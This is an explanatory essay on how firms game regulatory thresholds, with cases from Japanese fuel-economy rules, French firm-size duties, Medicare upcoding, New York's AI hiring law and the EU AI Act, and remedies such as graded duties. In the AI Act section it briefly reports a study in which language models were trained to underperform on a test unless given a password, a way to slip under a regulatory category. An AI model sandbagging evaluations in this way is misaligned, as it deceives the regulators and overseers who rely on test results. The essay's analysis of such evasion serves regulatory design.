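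Relabelling a tool and shifting a measured value are both gaming, but they call for different remedies. An inspector can catch relabelling by checking what the tool does. When a firm splits the value between subsidiaries, each subsidiary's figure is accurate, so closer inspection won't help, and the law needs a rule that adds the figures together.

A firm that lowers the risk can look the same from outside as one that only shifts the measured value. A recruiter who clicks through 250 applications in ten minutes brings the count down to 950 without catching any mistakes. To know whether the boundary works, a regulator therefore has to measure the harm separately from the quantity that triggers the duties.

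### How far will firms go?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many firms a line will move. A firm starts at a distance d above the line. If it stays there, its duties cost C. If it cuts the measured quantity by d, it escapes the duties, but the cut costs k × d²/2, where k stands for how hard the quantity is to change. The square means that small cuts are cheap and each further cut costs more than the last. The firm moves below the line if

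k × d²/2 < C, which is the same as d < √(2C/k)

If the duties cost €2 million, for example, and k is 4, the distance is √(4/4) = 1, so every firm up to one unit above the line moves below it. A firm 0.9 units above the line spends €1.62 million to save €2 million. A firm 1.1 units above would have to spend €2.42 million, so it accepts the duties. A plot of all the firms would show a crowd just below the line and a gap just above it.

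Making the quantity four times easier to change doubles the distance, as does making the duties four times heavier, because only the ratio of C to k matters. Legislators often debate how heavy the duties should be, but seldom how easily firms can change the quantity that triggers them.

Now suppose that the duties start from zero at the line and rise by 0.5 for each unit above it. A firm keeps cutting as long as the next small cut costs less than it saves, so it stops at 0.5/4 = 0.125. Only firms within 0.125 of the line get below it, but every other firm above the line also cuts by 0.125, so grading the duties spreads the adjustment across more firms without ending it. If firms are spread evenly up to four units above the line, where the graded duties also reach 2, the total amount of cutting is almost the same under both rules. It costs the firms more than five times as much under the single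 line, because fewer firms make larger, more expensive cuts. The graded rule therefore achieves about the same improvement for less money if the cuts really lower the risk, and wastes less money if they are manipulation.

The model fits quantities that a firm changes gradually. It doesn't fit relabelling, because rewriting a brochure costs about the same for a firm far above the line as for one just over it. If the new wording costs less than complying with the duties and nobody checks it, all the firms in the class will leave. An inspector who looks only for a cluster of firms just under the line will miss this.

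### Heavier cars

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars. The target falls in steps, so a car just below a step can get a much easier target by gaining a few kilograms. Under the older of two recent schedules, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at 1,520 kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined all new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of cars at weights between the steps to estimate how many there would have been at each weight without them. At 1,520 kilograms, they found 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted. They estimate that the rules led carmakers to make about 10 per cent of the cars heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms.

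The clusters are right at the steps, in bands only 10 kilograms wide. When the government introduced a schedule with steps at other weights in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps. It is hard to think of anything other than the rules that could explain both facts.

The cars really were heavier, so the carmakers didn't falsify anything. But heavier cars burn more fuel, which the rules were meant to save, and they are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the extra deaths cost about $1 billion a year, which corresponds to roughly a hundred deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

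The government had a sensible reason to take weight into account, because a single target would be far more expensive for makers of large cars to meet. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule did better than a single target when carmakers could not trade credits. The cost of needlessly added weight offset part of that gain, and trading would have evened out costs more effectively.

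The same study also follows 675 cars from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 the government began to subsidise buyers of any model that beat the fuel economy target for its weight. The subsidy was about $1,000 for most cars. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified had gained both fuel economy and weight. Very small "kei" cars, whose targets barely changed with weight, mostly gained fuel economy and became slightly lighter. Buyers of kei cars may care more about fuel, so the targets may not explain the whole difference. Still, where extra weight did little to lower the target, carmakers mostly improved fuel economy, as the government intended.

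Firms can game named categories as well as numerical ones. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a small Chrysler from 2001. The company chose the distance between the car's wheels so that it met American environmental regulators' definition of a light truck, which had less burdensome requirements than a passenger car.

### Firms with 49 employees

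French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council to consult employees' representatives, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of about 200,000 manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, and from the break in that pattern they inferred that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

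The spike at 49 seems to come from firms under-reporting their own size in those tax records, rather than refusing to grow past the line as in the model. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted employees from payroll data, which firms find hard to falsify because mistakes bring heavy fines. With exactly the same definition of size, the spike disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two.

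Firms risked little by declaring a false size, since it didn't affect their taxes or bring a penalty, and labour inspectors didn't use the figure. But it was often the only public figure for a firm's size, so a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent where the declared size reached 50 employees, but hardly rose where the real size reached 50.

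Garicano and colleagues had found that their estimate held across several measures of firm size, because it depends mostly on a lasting shortage of firms above 50 employees rather than on the spike. This answers part of the objection, but their method assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law, and the works-council figures show that many don't. The under-reporting firms also grew about as fast afterwards as similar firms that reported honestly. Most of the spike therefore came from under-reporting, and politicians were wrong to cite it as proof that the rules had kept firms small.

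### Sicker patients

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each patient based on diagnosis. In the 1980s many diagnoses had two payment codes, a higher one for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and a lower one for the rest. Officials found that age by itself made little difference to costs, and in 1988 they stopped using it to assign patients to the higher code. Payments then rose by an average of 11 per cent for the higher code and fell by 6 per cent for the lower one.

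Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) studied this change, which affected 43 per cent of Medicare admissions. The data were a 20 per cent sample of admissions from 1985 to 1991, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Hospitals moved patients into the higher-paying codes, especially where the gap in payment had widened most, and gained $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little sign that they treated these patients differently. Hospitals spent the extra money on care across all diagnoses.

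Some of the new codes may have been right, because a hospital that earns nothing for recording a complication may not bother to record it. But changing codes alone could raise a hospital's profit margin by five percentage points or more, and *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) found that hospitals with more unused opportunity to upcode were more likely to replace their managers with a for-profit team. A regulator therefore can't count on the scruples of a firm's current managers, because they may be replaced.

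In 2007 Medicare introduced finer grades of severity to match payments more closely to patients' needs, but this did not end upcoding. According to the preliminary results in *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018), hospitals then recorded their patients as 4 to 6 per cent sicker. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth*, studied hospital stays in five states from 2011 to 2019 and attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the most severe category to upcoding. They estimated the extra payments in 2019 at $14.6 billion, according to Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?*

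### What firms might do about the AI Act

Yew and colleagues set out systematically to find similar moves under the EU's AI Act. They looked for conduct that obeys the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and costs less than complying, and they sorted what they found into three levels. A firm may try to stay outside the law's scope, to fit one of its exemptions, or to land in a lighter category:

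| Level | Possible moves under the AI Act | Earlier parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Put a person or a simple rule-based program between the model and the customer; run the model outside the EU and send in only a person's conclusions | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, so that EU rules on genetically modified organisms did not apply |
| Exemptions | Organise commercial work as research; publish a model as open source but on terms that make it of little use to anyone else | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research |
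| Categories | Sell a teaching system as a general-purpose model; choose benchmarks on which a model looks weak; distil a small model from a large one | Chrysler's light truck |

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues call them hypotheses and write that there is little documentation of such behaviour under the Act so far. The evidence for these predictions comes mainly from older episodes in other fields, many outside the EU.

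Some of the predictions look weak. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations, so having a person receive them would probably not take the software out of scope. Yew and colleagues concede that the Act's preamble addresses the route through a foreign office, since it extends the law to foreign firms that intend their output for use in the EU. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which came out after their paper, a provider that markets a teaching system as suitable for everything would make the high-risk uses part of its intended purpose.

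Other moves seem more likely to work. The research exemption doesn't clearly exclude a company's own commercial research. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties, so it has a reason to steer the model with written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the result is the same. Yew and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to do badly on a test unless the user supplied a password. A developer could use this method to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. Yew and colleagues compare it with Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during testing. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal, though, so the comparison fits poorly in a list of lawful moves.

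Compliance costs give firms a motive to avoid higher-risk categories. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Rewriting a system's marketing material costs far less. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, concludes that firms will split up or rebrand their systems until risk classes mainly move harm to less visible places. The paper offers no data, and the Japanese kei cars suggest that displacement is not inevitable. Its proposal that legislators simulate firms' reactions before they pass a rule is still reasonable, and even the small model above would show them which boundaries are easy to evade.

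### When employers decide whether a law covers them

The best evidence about AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore fall into different classes. An employer that wants to leave the class can write a policy that gives the score the same weight as the interview. Nobody reviews that decision, and an outsider would struggle to tell how recruiters weigh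 the score in practice.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for evidence of compliance about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Employers that posted neither were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition, or had it audited and kept the results private. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a firm that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover.

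Almost every figure in the published audits was above 0.8, the level below which American employers conventionally worry. Auditors calculate each figure by dividing the rate at which the tool selects a group of applicants by the rate for the most successful group. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad figures also had good reason not to publish them. A published audit could help applicants sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost an employer far more than the law's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

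The number of companies with public audit results has grown slowly. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five soon after the law began. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that an online tracker listed 25 a year later, and that some employers had become wary of using the tools at all. An employer that gives up its tool actually leaves the regulated class, but this helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace the tool are fairer, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

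In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller's press release, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve.

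New York's legislators required an independent check at the wrong stage. An outside auditor examines the tool after the employer has accepted that the law applies, but nobody from outside checks whether it does.

### Training just under the line

It is harder for a firm to argue that its system falls below a computation threshold than that it falls outside a definition such as New York's. Yew and colleagues expect developers to avoid the EU's 10^25-operation threshold by distilling smaller models, using better training methods, or spreading training over so many devices that nobody can add up the operations. They don't name a developer that has deliberately trained a model to finish just below the threshold.

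Outsiders would have great difficulty proving that developers keep models just under the 10^25 threshold to avoid regulation. Ito and Sallee had thousands of cars, accurate weights, and regulatory steps that moved during the study. Only a few dozen models are near the 10^25 threshold, and it has not moved. Outside estimates of computation are also rough enough to hide a cluster just under the threshold or create a false one. A single model just under it, such as Qwen-2.5 72B, is weak evidence, because a developer can end up there through its budget or chip supply.

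The leading developers have little to gain from gaming this threshold, because their largest models use about a hundred times as much computation. The incentive is strongest for developers planning to use perhaps one to three times 10^25 operations, who could train with less computation or distil a model from an existing one and lose little capability. If the Commission raises the threshold, officials could test for gaming by checking whether a cluster of models just below the old threshold has moved to just below the new one. Developers already have to track their computation, so officials could compare records from before and after the change.

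### Making escape less worthwhile

In the model, a legislature can reduce the jump in duties at the line, choose a quantity that is harder to change, or make it less certain that a firm below the line will stay out of the class. The table starts from duties of 2 and a k of 4.

| Rule | Distance from which firms move below the line |
|---|---|
| One line, as before | 1 |
| Duties half as heavy | 0.71 |
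| Quantity four times as hard to change | 0.5 |
| Officials put half of the escaping firms back in the class | 0.71 |
| Officials put three-quarters of them back | 0.5 |
| Duties that rise by 0.5 per unit | 0.125 |

Graded duties resist gaming best by a wide margin, but many duties, such as notifying the Commission about a model, can't be graded. Testing and reporting duties can grow with the measured quantity. For instance, the number of hours that outside testers get with a model could rise with its training computation. Grading makes compliance more complex, because a firm has to work out its exact position on the scale as well as which side of a line it is on. It also does little to prevent misreporting when firms can misreport without consequence, as in the French tax returns, because a firm that can leave out one employee can just as easily leave out ten.

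A category with several triggers can be more expensive to escape if meeting any one of them is enough. Suppose a developer is over both a computation threshold and a spending threshold. Getting under the first would cost it 1.5, getting under the second would cost 1, and complying with the duties would cost 2. If the law applies to developers over either threshold, this one would have to make both changes to escape, at a cost of 2.5, so it accepts the duties. If the law applies only to developers over both, it makes the cheaper change and escapes. California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold, and a company that wanted to avoid those duties would surely trim a training run before it gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

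The "or" rule catches more harmless models, and it loses its advantage if a developer can get below both thresholds with one change, such as moving a project into a new company. California's revenue test blocks that move by including affiliates, and a computation test could do the same.

A presumption makes the firm argue that a rule doesn't apply to it, as the EU's does for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. New York could similarly presume that any software that scores applicants is covered unless the employer shows otherwise. The 373 employers in the student survey without a posted audit would then have had to respond, though those without such software could have done so in one sentence. But harmless firms would have to prove they are harmless, and officials would have to read the proofs. If most firms in a class have a good case for being excluded, the presumption produces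 little besides paperwork.

A power to designate, which the Commission has for general-purpose models, lets officials put a firm in the class even though it is below the line. As the table shows, occasional use has only a modest effect. Officials who put back half of the escaping firms reduce the distance by less than a third, and they have to find three-quarters of them to halve it. The power also removes some of the certainty that made a line attractive. Even a small developer that was never trying to escape can't be sure of its duties, and officials who are short of staff may designate whichever firms have been in the news.

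### Checking what firms report

When firms can simply misreport, doing so saves them money if the duties cost more than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the duties cost 2 and the fine is 10, an authority has to catch more than one offender in five to deter misreporting. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine in New York at $547,500 a year. If the city caught one offender in thirty and always imposed the maximum, an employer that stayed silent would pay about $18,000 a year on average.

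Authorities can cheaply raise the chance of detection if someone else already keeps an accurate record. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that French officials use payroll data to check firms' size. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the bills of cloud companies that rent out chips, which record how much computation a developer bought. These bills would not cover developers that use their own chips, and they are commercially sensitive.

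American health officials have used a more laborious check, in which specialists recoded the patient records behind a sample of hospital bills without seeing the hospitals' original codes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* reports that 20.8 per cent of the bills from 1985 had errors that put the patient in the wrong payment class, and that 61.7 per cent of these errors favoured the hospital. Honest mistakes should favour each side about equally. AI regulators could use this test without having to prove intent. They would reclassify a random sample of products, and if the firms' mistakes mostly put products in a less strictly regulated class, they would know that confusion alone did not explain them.

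Exposure can also reduce gaming. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, found that upcoding rose most at hospitals that converted to for-profit status and dropped significantly after 1996 in response to bad publicity and lawsuits. But by then it had been going on for years, and the later figures from the five states suggest the effect did not last.

Yew and colleagues recommend that independent assessors, rather than providers, carry out the risk assessments under the AI Act. They point out that, according to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should be limited for now because certifiers lack experience. An assessor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a reason to judge the provider favorably. If the authority assigned assessors at random, that reason would disappear, but providers could no longer choose an assessor who knows their kind of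 product.

### Moving the line, or choosing a better one

Scheduled revisions let a regulator close gaps that firms have found. They work well when products have changed in ways nobody foresaw, for example when a tool replaces its ranking with written character sketches. They do less against firms that cluster just under a threshold. Japan's carmakers moved to the new steps after a revision, and Medicare's 1988 revision made the problem worse because removing an irrelevant criterion widened the payment gap between the remaining codes. Before each revision, officials should check how it would change the size of the jump at the boundary, as well as whether the new classes would be more accurate.

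In a 2019 reform, France kept the threshold but delayed some of the duties, including profit-sharing, until a firm has been above it for five consecutive years. A firm with a temporary rush of orders no longer has a reason to hide employees. Five years is far too long for AI models, which developers replace within months, but a rule could count a developer's total computation over a year rather than measuring each training run separately. The developer would then gain nothing by dividing one large run into several smaller ones.

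Technical specifications can block some ways of avoiding regulation in advance. Yew and colleagues want standards bodies to specify how developers should count operations when they spread training over many devices, and they want legislators to confirm that a model wrapped in ordinary software is still an AI system. Each clarification closes one gap but risks covering products that nobody meant to regulate. They also mention a more severe proposal from other scholars to rename the law the "Algorithms Act" and cover conventional software too. Firms could then no longer escape the law by calling their AI something else, but even software as simple as a payroll spreadsheet might require legal advice.

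A category boundary resists gaming most reliably when a firm can't change category without also lowering the risk. Japan's car buyers would have been safer if heavier cars had not earned an easier fuel-economy target. The EU's new ban on systems that produce fake intimate images has this kind of boundary, since an image generator escapes the ban only if its safeguards work. Firms could still game the test of those safeguards, so the authorities would have to keep the test prompts secret and change them often. Inspectors will also disagree about safeguards more often than about a car's weight.
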